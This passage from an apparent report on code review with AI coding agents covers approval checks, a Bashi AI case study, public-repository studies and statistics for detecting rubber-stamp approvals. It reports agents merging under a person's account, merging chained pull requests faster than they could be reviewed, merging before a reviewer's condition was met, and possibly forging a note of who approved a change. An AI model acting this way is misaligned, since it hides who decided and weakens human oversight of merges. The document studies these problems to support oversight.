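4. List the runs of the required test on the same commit that started before the merge, and take the latest.
5. Require that run to have passed and finished before the merge.

A pull request passes only if it meets both requirements. If the developer at the online shop pushes another commit after a colleague approves, the old approval fails step 3. If the tests start a minute after the merge and then pass, the pull request still fails because the results came too late to inform the decision to merge. Manji also retrieved the results of every test run, because GitHub returns only the latest by default, so a rerun could hide an earlier result.

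| Period and destination | Merges | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 27 September, all branches | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, main branch | 263 | 263 |
| From 3 October, other branches | 10 | 4 |

In the first period, administrators could still merge without an approval, so most merges failed for lack of one. Nearly all the failures in the second period came while the team's safeguards were suspended. The six failures after 3 October were in a chain of pull requests that built on each other, in working branches that the rule didn't cover. An agent merged seven of these pull requests in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the code of the next pull request, so that pull request's approval was for an old version and its tests had not yet run on the new one.

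Passing the check is good evidence that another account approved the exact version the team merged, and that the required test had passed on it. It doesn't establish that the two accounts represented two people, or that anyone read the code. Agents can easily satisfy the version requirement. At Bashi AI, most of their approvals came from a script that first confirmed that the tests had passed on the latest commit.

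The approval that satisfies the check may be the least informative one. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because the code had changed. In 29 cases, the change only updated the branch from main. Engineers who had already read the pull request then had to approve it again, which one of them described as "close to zero effort". The check has to ignore the dismissed approval, but an analyst measuring how closely someone read the change should keep it.

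### Long reviews and conditional approvals

The text of a review can also be misleading. One engineer's account approved all eight pull requests in that chain within about ten minutes, and each approval came with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. A measure based on silent or one-word approvals would not flag any of them.

Even if every review had been only 459 characters long, the engineer would have had to type about 60 words a minute, without pausing to read code, to write the last seven in that time. The engineer could have written them beforehand, but one of the two engineers told Manji that agents draft reviews like these and that a person checks them before posting. GitHub doesn't record how closely anyone checked these eight.

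Agent drafts also weaken several of the better signs of attention. An agent can explain the cause of a bug on behalf of a person who has never opened the file. If the agent also drafted the inline comments, their draft times no longer show that the person had started reading by then.

Conditional approvals are also misleading. On 16 October, one of the engineers approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that the software would otherwise have accepted as valid. GitHub stored both as ordinary approvals. Manji's account merged both pull requests before anyone had met the condition, and the engineer later opened a separate pull request with the fix for one of them.

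These approvals would score highly on a text-based measure because the reviewer found and described a specific problem. But anyone counting approvals would conclude that the reviewer thought the code was ready. Manji advises putting conditions in a request for changes, which GitHub can enforce.

### What the two engineers read and delegated

On 18 October, Manji asked the engineers, whom the study calls E1 and E2, how they review. They rated three statements from 1 to 5, where 5 is the strongest agreement:

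| Statement | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|
| I read and understand every changed line of agents' work | 3 | 4 |
| Reviewing it takes as much effort as reviewing a colleague's | 3 | 4 |
| I know whether a person or an agent prepared a pull request from someone else's account | 2 | 3 |

E1 usually reads a good part of the change. Agents read it line by line, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then reads their findings and the exact text of the draft, and decides whether to post it, whether to block the change and which problems need follow-up. E1 leaves agents to confirm that the code hasn't changed since the last approval. E2 concentrates on the tests the agent wrote and on whether the solution is needlessly complicated.

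E1 and E2 both said that review was most useful when they compared the change with something outside it. E1 ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automatic checks. E2 gave the example of trying boundary values, which would show what the online shop does with an order of exactly €100. Neither activity necessarily leaves a trace in the pull request. E2 saw little value in reading only the changed lines, as a model would.

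Two people's answers to their own manager can't show how developers in general work with agents, but they suggest that an approval can involve two kinds of depth: how closely the agent read the code and how closely the person checked the agent. A person who checks only what the agent reported, however carefully, may miss whatever the agent missed.

### Who merges agents' pull requests in public projects

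Researchers who study public projects have no transcripts, so they have to use account names to infer who acted. Chung and Hassan (2026) did this in *Collaborator or Assistant?* for 29,585 agent pull requests from AIDev's curated subset. They classified each pull request by who started it, meaning whoever made the first commit, and by who "approved" it, meaning the account that merged it. This gives six groups, since a person or an agent could start the work, and a person, an agent or nobody could merge it.

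At least 96% of the pull requests from Copilot, Devin and Cursor counted as started by an agent, while at least 95.6% of those from Codex and Claude Code counted as started by a person. Accounts that looked automated made only 54 merges across all five tools, 0.24% of the total. Chung and Hassan conclude that agents do much of the work but people keep almost all the authority to merge.

They then examined the 54 merges individually. In 33, a person had reviewed the change before the automated account merged it, so the account was probably carrying out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. A person could still have set those to merge once the tests passed, so the researchers treat 21 as an upper bound on the merges that agents decided on themselves.

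But 21 is an upper bound only for merges from accounts that look automated. The researchers counted an account as an agent if GitHub labelled it a bot or if its name contained a term such as "copilot" or "claude". That rule would count an ordinary personal account like Manji's as human, along with the 310 or more merges that agents made through it. Chung and Hassan warn that the logs identify who carried out a merge, not who decided on it. The Bashi AI data suggests this limitation affects far more than the 54 cases they examined.

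The same problem affects their division of the tools into "collaborators", which start work themselves, and "assistants", which people direct. Coding agents wrote all of these pull requests, but Devin works through its own account and Codex through the developer's, so the same task could count as agent-started in one case and human-started in the other.

Chung and Hassan also compared the tools within 34 repositories that used both kinds, and the gap in agent-started work was still 97 percentage points. This suggests that differences between projects don't explain the gap, but a difference in how the tools sign their commits would produce the same result.

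Their sample also leaves out 42% of Copilot's pull requests because the data contained no merge or closure for them. Most of these had reached a limit of 30 recorded events, so the sample probably underrepresents Copilot's longest discussions.

Agents using people's accounts could also distort trends. In the Carnegie Mellon data, unreviewed merges of agents' work became much rarer between mid-2025 and February 2026. People may have started looking at changes they used to ignore, but some may instead have had agents comment under their names, and public records can't be used to tell the two apart.

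### GitHub's rules on approvals by AI

Long before GitHub had an AI reviewer, it had to decide whether a program's approval should count. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, can submit reviews, so a developer could satisfy an approval rule without involving a colleague. GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to prevent this, but continued to count these approvals by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

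GitHub was more cautious with Copilot. Its documentation says that the AI reviewer normally submits a "comment" review, which doesn't count towards required approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that since September, administrators have been able to let it submit approvals that do count. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain repositories or files. New commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they cancel a person's.

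Each Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, even where Copilot can't approve it. This assessment doesn't count as an approval, but it could influence the person who gives one.

Copilot can also review changes that Copilot wrote. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent. Approval from the developer who requested such a change still doesn't count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. GitHub can apply that rule only because it knows who gave Copilot the task. It doesn't know this when an agent opens a pull request through a developer's login.

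Copilot's approvals are easier to measure than those at Bashi AI because they come from a recognizable account. GitHub's November update, *Copilot code review* (2026), also lets programs identify Copilot's output directly. Analysts should report Copilot's approvals separately from human ones. If a team enables them halfway through a year, the share of merges with an approval could stay at 100% while the share with a human approval falls.

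Other vendors offer similar products. Cursor's can approve pull requests below a risk level that the team sets. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation that would record whether the user had done so. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a check that reads a policy file in the repository, which can set how many people must approve changes to a given part of the code and where Claude may approve. Requiring two people to approve a change is useful only if agents can't act through those people's accounts.

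### Recording who decided

Giving agents their own accounts isn't enough to stop their approvals from counting on GitHub, because, as Manji points out, the permission an agent needs to open a pull request also lets it submit reviews. The approval rule has to exclude agents too. A team can do this by requiring a code owner's approval and listing only people in the code-owners file, which records who is responsible for each part of the code. Agents can then still comment, but their approvals won't satisfy the rule.

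Once agents have separate identities, the platform can record more about them. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a log that marks the actor as an agent and identifies the person who started the work and the agent session, if there is one. Enterprise owners can search the last 180 days of entries. An analyst could use the log to trace an action to a session, but the person who started the session may have had no part in a later decision to approve. Farrag and Saber also found that the audit log's fields for a submitted review don't include the verdict, so an analyst would have to match the entry to the review stored with the pull request.

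A note of who decided isn't sufficient evidence if the agent can write the note. An agent could add "approved on the lead's instructions" to a review even if the lead had given none. Manji argues that the evidence has to come through a channel the agent can't use, such as an account that only the person can access.

That would show who accepted the change, though the person could still click "approve" on an agent's recommendation without reading anything. Manji therefore suggests that teams state what an approval means and periodically ask reviewers what they read. For E1, an approval means that E1 checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, so an auditor would be wrong to assume E1 had read every line.

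Bashi AI had tried few of these remedies. Three days after the study period ended, its agents were still using Manji's account, though the company planned to give them their own identities before the audit. Separate identities would help with future merges, but they can't be used to determine who decided on the 71 merges the team has already made.

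## Combining the signals to find rubber-stamp approvals

A lack of comments, a fast approval and a rising approval rate are each weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Combining them can help, but only if the analyst first removes the cases where they are misleading. The following procedure draws on several studies, none of which tested it as a whole.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Choose the changes that need review. Set aside drafts, library updates and anything that software approved on its own, and count them separately. This can alter an analysis's conclusions. When Kansab and colleagues removed such changes, predictions of review time improved significantly in 53% of their comparisons, and in one group of projects a different feature became the most important. They also warn that some ordinary changes show no activity because colleagues reviewed them aloud, so a filter can't simply drop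 every change without a comment.
2. Remove machine activity. Duma and colleagues recommend separating human review, automation and steering where possible. If agents use people's accounts, this takes session logs as well as account names.
3. Fix the version and the clock. Treat everything a reviewer did on one pull request as a single review, start the clock when they could first see the code, and count only lines they hadn't already reviewed. Those lines can be hard to identify. In 51 of the 106 dismissed approvals that Manji counted, the approved commit was no longer in the pull request's history because someone had rewritten the branch.
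4. Compare each signal with the repository's own baseline for similar changes, grouped by size, type and whether an agent wrote them. If reviewers silently approve 80% of small test changes, silence on another one means little. If they silently approve only 10% of large payment changes, it means much more. Baselines also go out of date. At Meta, Adams and colleagues report, the number of significant lines per human-landed diff more than doubled in a year.
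5. Combine the signals. A simple rule flags an approval when at least two signals are unusual for that kind of change.
6. Have people re-review a random sample of flagged and unflagged approvals, without telling them which are which.

Filtering out routine changes, bots and outdated approvals has the strongest published support, because researchers have measured how much these distort review data. The baselines have some support, since a change's size and type clearly affect how much reviewers write. There is much less evidence that the combined flags identify rubber stamps, so a team shouldn't trust them without the re-review.

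The re-review can also catch rubber-stamp approvals that the baselines miss. In a repository where almost everyone approves payment changes unread, a silent approval after one minute is normal, so the detector won't flag it. Re-reviewers can still find it among the unflagged approvals.

Rereading the code can reveal a bug the reviewer missed, but if the change is sound, someone has to ask the reviewer questions to find out whether they read it carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a formal version of this for AI companies. Auditors would give short notice, then ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain, without using AI, what it does, why they built it that way and how it fails. Nobody has yet piloted the full audits, but a team could ask its reviewers a few such questions soon after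 they approve a pull request.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a team gives 1,000 approvals in a month and 200 of them are shallow. Its detector catches 80% of the shallow approvals and wrongly flags 15% of the careful ones. The table compares this with a month in which only 50 approvals are shallow.

| | 200 shallow | 50 shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow approvals flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Careful approvals flagged | 120 | about 143 |
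| All approvals flagged | 280 | about 183 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 57% | 22% |

The detector works equally well in both months. Its precision falls because there are fewer shallow approvals to find and more careful ones to flag by mistake. When a team's reviewers become more careful, a larger share of the detector's flags will therefore be false alarms.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that detects computer break-ins, and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor. The same is true here. With 50 shallow approvals, a detector that caught every one would have a precision of only 26%. Halving the rate of false flags to 7.5% would raise precision to 36%, even if the detector then missed a fifth of the shallow approvals.

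### Estimating the true share of shallow approvals

In the month with 200 shallow approvals, the detector flags 28% of all approvals, although only 20% are shallow. This error could cause a false warning on a dashboard, because Waydev treats anything above 25% on its *Total Rubber Stamped PRs* metric as a warning sign.

If the team knows the detector's error rates, it can correct for them. The flagged share has two parts:

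*flagged share = catch rate × true share + false-flag rate × (1 − true share)*

Solving for the true share gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)*

For this team, the formula gives (0.28 − 0.15) ÷ (0.80 − 0.15) = 20%. In the month with 50 shallow approvals, the flagged share is about 18% and the formula gives 5%. The flagged share therefore fell by only about a third, although the actual share of shallow approvals fell by three-quarters.

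The correction isn't always large. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it to an automated scan for vulnerabilities in add-ons for AI agents. The scan flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and a manual check of 200 showed that it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the rest. The corrected share was 26.5%, because misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

A team can estimate the detector's error rates from its re-reviews, but it has to weight them. Suppose people re-review 100 of 280 flagged approvals and 100 of 720 unflagged ones, and find 57 shallow approvals among the flagged and 6 among the unflagged. Each flagged approval in the sample represents 2.8 approvals, and each unflagged one represents 7.2. The detector therefore caught an estimated 160 shallow approvals and missed about 43, for a catch rate of 79%. Without the weights, the catch rate would come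 out too high, at 57 out of 63, or 90%.

Those two numbers already add up to about 200 shallow approvals in 1,000, give or take 4 percentage points, so the team doesn't need the formula for a month it has sampled. The formula is useful in later months, when nobody repeats the sampling.

Estimates for later months can be imprecise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to AI models that grade answers, and gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. If a team estimated its error rates from 100 known shallow approvals and 100 known careful ones, the interval around 20% would run from about 9% to 29%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-flag rate, so adding known careful approvals to the sample would help more than adding shallow ones.

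The formula divides by zero if the detector is equally likely to flag shallow and careful approvals. It can also give a negative answer, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls meaningless. If the team's detector flagged only 12% of approvals, the estimate would be −5%. A slightly negative result could be due to chance, but a clearly negative one would mean that the error rates had changed.

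The main danger is that the detector's error rates can change, especially when a team compares agents' pull requests with people's. Suppose 10% of approvals are shallow in both groups, but developers give agents easier tasks, so the detector wrongly flags 30% of careful approvals on agents' work, compared with 15% on people's. It will then flag 35% of all approvals on agents' work. Correcting that figure with the 15% rate gives an estimate of 31% shallow approvals, about three times the true share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for different groups without a justification. To compare the two groups, a team should re-review samples from both.

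### Signals that share a cause

Two signals together are weaker evidence than they seem if the same thing can trigger both. For example, a careful reviewer approves an easy change quickly and without comment, which triggers both the speed signal and the silence signal. Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine tests for a disease, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls it a strong assumption that the results are independent.

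Suppose the 800 careful approvals cover 400 easy changes and 400 hard ones. On easy changes, 60% of careful approvals are silent and 60% are fast. On hard changes, both figures are 10%. Across all careful approvals, 35% are silent and 35% are fast, so an analyst who assumed the signals were independent would expect about 12%, or 98 approvals, to be both silent and fast. If the signals are independent only among changes of the same difficulty, the actual number is 148.

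Suppose also that half of the 200 shallow approvals are on easy changes, and that 72% of shallow approvals are both silent and fast whatever the difficulty. A detector that requires both signals would give these results:

| Changes | Shallow approvals flagged | Careful approvals flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 100 | 144 of 400 | 33% |
| Hard | 72 of 100 | 4 of 400 | 95% |
| All | 144 of 200 | 148 of 800 | 49% |

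The same pair of signals is strong evidence of a rubber stamp on a hard change but weak evidence on an easy one. This is the main reason to compare similar changes. Size and type only roughly separate easy changes from hard ones, so some easy changes will still be grouped with hard ones.

Combining signals is more useful when one of them is a signal that easy changes don't trigger. *Rubber-Stamp Reviews*, a guide from minware, which sells engineering metrics, combines a low rate of thorough reviews with very short latency and a low merge success rate. A month of easy changes could produce the first two, but it wouldn't normally make merges fail. The guide doesn't report how accurately the combination identifies rubber stamps.

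### When the measure becomes a target

Reviewers who know that the detector checks for missing comments and fast approvals can avoid both without reading any more code. They can type a filler comment, or have an agent write one, and wait half an hour before clicking "approve".

Splitting pull requests can also hide fast approvals. Suppose an author divides a 400-line change into ten pull requests of 40 lines and opens them together. If a colleague approves all ten half an hour later, each review appears to have taken 30 minutes, at 80 lines an hour. But the colleague would have had to read at least 800 lines an hour to get through all ten. An analyst can catch this by adding up the lines each person approved in the same period. A split isn't always an attempt to cheat, though, since smaller changes are often easier to review.

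Documented cases of people gaming review metrics are scarce. *Pitfalls of tracking developer activity metrics*, by Bruneaux, reports one from an interview with Bryan Finster, who founded a center at Walmart to improve how its teams deliver software. A Walmart director asked a team why its number of review comments didn't exceed the minimum that GitPrime, a tool that tracks developers' activity, recommended. The team responded by adding more words to its comments. The account is secondhand and covers only one team, but it shows how easily reviewers can write more without looking harder at the code.

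Other examples are less reliable. Di Chiappari's *The Dev Metrics Game* satirizes review-depth metrics by advising reviewers to complain about spacing, ask questions they can already answer and split reviews into several sessions to inflate the review time. LinkedIn's *Metrics and Performance Reviews* describes a hypothetical team that rubber-stamps changes because managers judge it on review times. An executive notices the team's speed and wants other teams to copy it.

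Gaming can also make the corrected estimate wrong. Suppose 200 of the example team's 1,000 approvals are still shallow, but filler comments now hide half of the ones the detector used to catch. The flagged share falls from 28% to 20%. With the old error rates, the formula gives a true share of about 8%, so the team would report a large improvement when none had happened. The team can guard against this by repeating the re-review after it announces a target.

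Research on rewards for developers suggests that targets can also have little effect. *Achievement Unlocked* (2022) studied a company that gave teams badges for good testing and deployment practices. Many developers called the deployment badges a game changer, but the researchers found no improvement in the measures they tracked. Teams with testing badges made relatively more bug-fixing commits but completed less work.

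In *EngThrive*, which describes how Microsoft measures developers' productivity, Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026) accept that people will game metrics and recommend metrics that people can improve only by doing something useful. One organization at Microsoft gave new hires a trivial first pull request, purely to shorten the time to their first submission. That time improved by 30%, and over their first year these hires submitted 23% more pull requests than a control group, though more pull requests don't necessarily mean better work. Interviews suggested that even a trivial change had made them set up their tools and learn the team's process.

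Reviewers can raise their comment counts without reading the code. The share of problems they catch, measured by re-reviewing a random sample of pull requests, is much harder to raise that way.

### Team trends and individual audits

LinkedIn argues for using activity data only in aggregate. Across 1,000 developers, differences in the kind of work people do largely even out. If managers use the same figures to judge individuals, people change their behavior and the figures stop being useful for anything else. DX, summarizing research on activity metrics, adds that developers fear them and may game them out of self-preservation. According to Houck and colleagues, Microsoft has no dashboards for individuals, and its team dashboards cover at least five people.

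However, the differences even out only in large groups. In a team of five, one person's month of library updates can noticeably change the silent-approval rate. A minimum of five people is sensible for privacy, but it doesn't make the rate reliable.

Team figures also don't show who needs help. Suppose ten reviewers each give 100 approvals. If one approves everything unread and the others are always careful, 10% of the team's approvals are shallow. The figure is the same if all ten skim a tenth of the changes they approve. In the first case, a manager should talk to one person, who may have too much to review. In the second, the team probably needs to change how it works. Managers need results for individual reviewers to know which case they have.

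But scoring individuals is unfair to experts who approve quickly and silently because they know the code well. Suppose Ines reviews 100 changes to a module she wrote and reads them all carefully. The detector wrongly flags 40 of her approvals because she is fast and rarely comments. Her colleague Tom skims 20 of the 100 changes he reviews, and the detector flags 28 of his approvals. A ranking by flags makes Ines look worse than Tom. Correcting for the detector's average error rates across the team doesn't help, because the corrected estimate is that 38% of Ines's approvals are shallow, when none are.

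A reasonable compromise is to report trends by team and investigate individual approvals without scoring reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues take a similar approach in their audits, where metrics can help auditors choose which work to examine but don't determine the result. A poor result can stop a release until somebody understands the work, but it must not lead to discipline or affect anyone's performance review. The people involved can appeal.

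They also recommend choosing some audits at random and reporting these separately from audits prompted by warning signs, because a sample of only suspicious approvals would make the team look worse than it is. They calculate that a 90% chance of finding at least one failure requires 45 random audits if 5% of the work would fail an audit, and nine if 25% would.

If re-reviewers keep finding shallow approvals by the same person in random samples, a manager has good reason to talk to that person, starting with their workload. A manager can also have that conversation after a long run of approvals or an impossibly fast one. Samples for one person are small, though. If re-reviewers checked 20 of Ines's approvals and found no shallow ones, her true share of shallow approvals could still be as high as about 14%.
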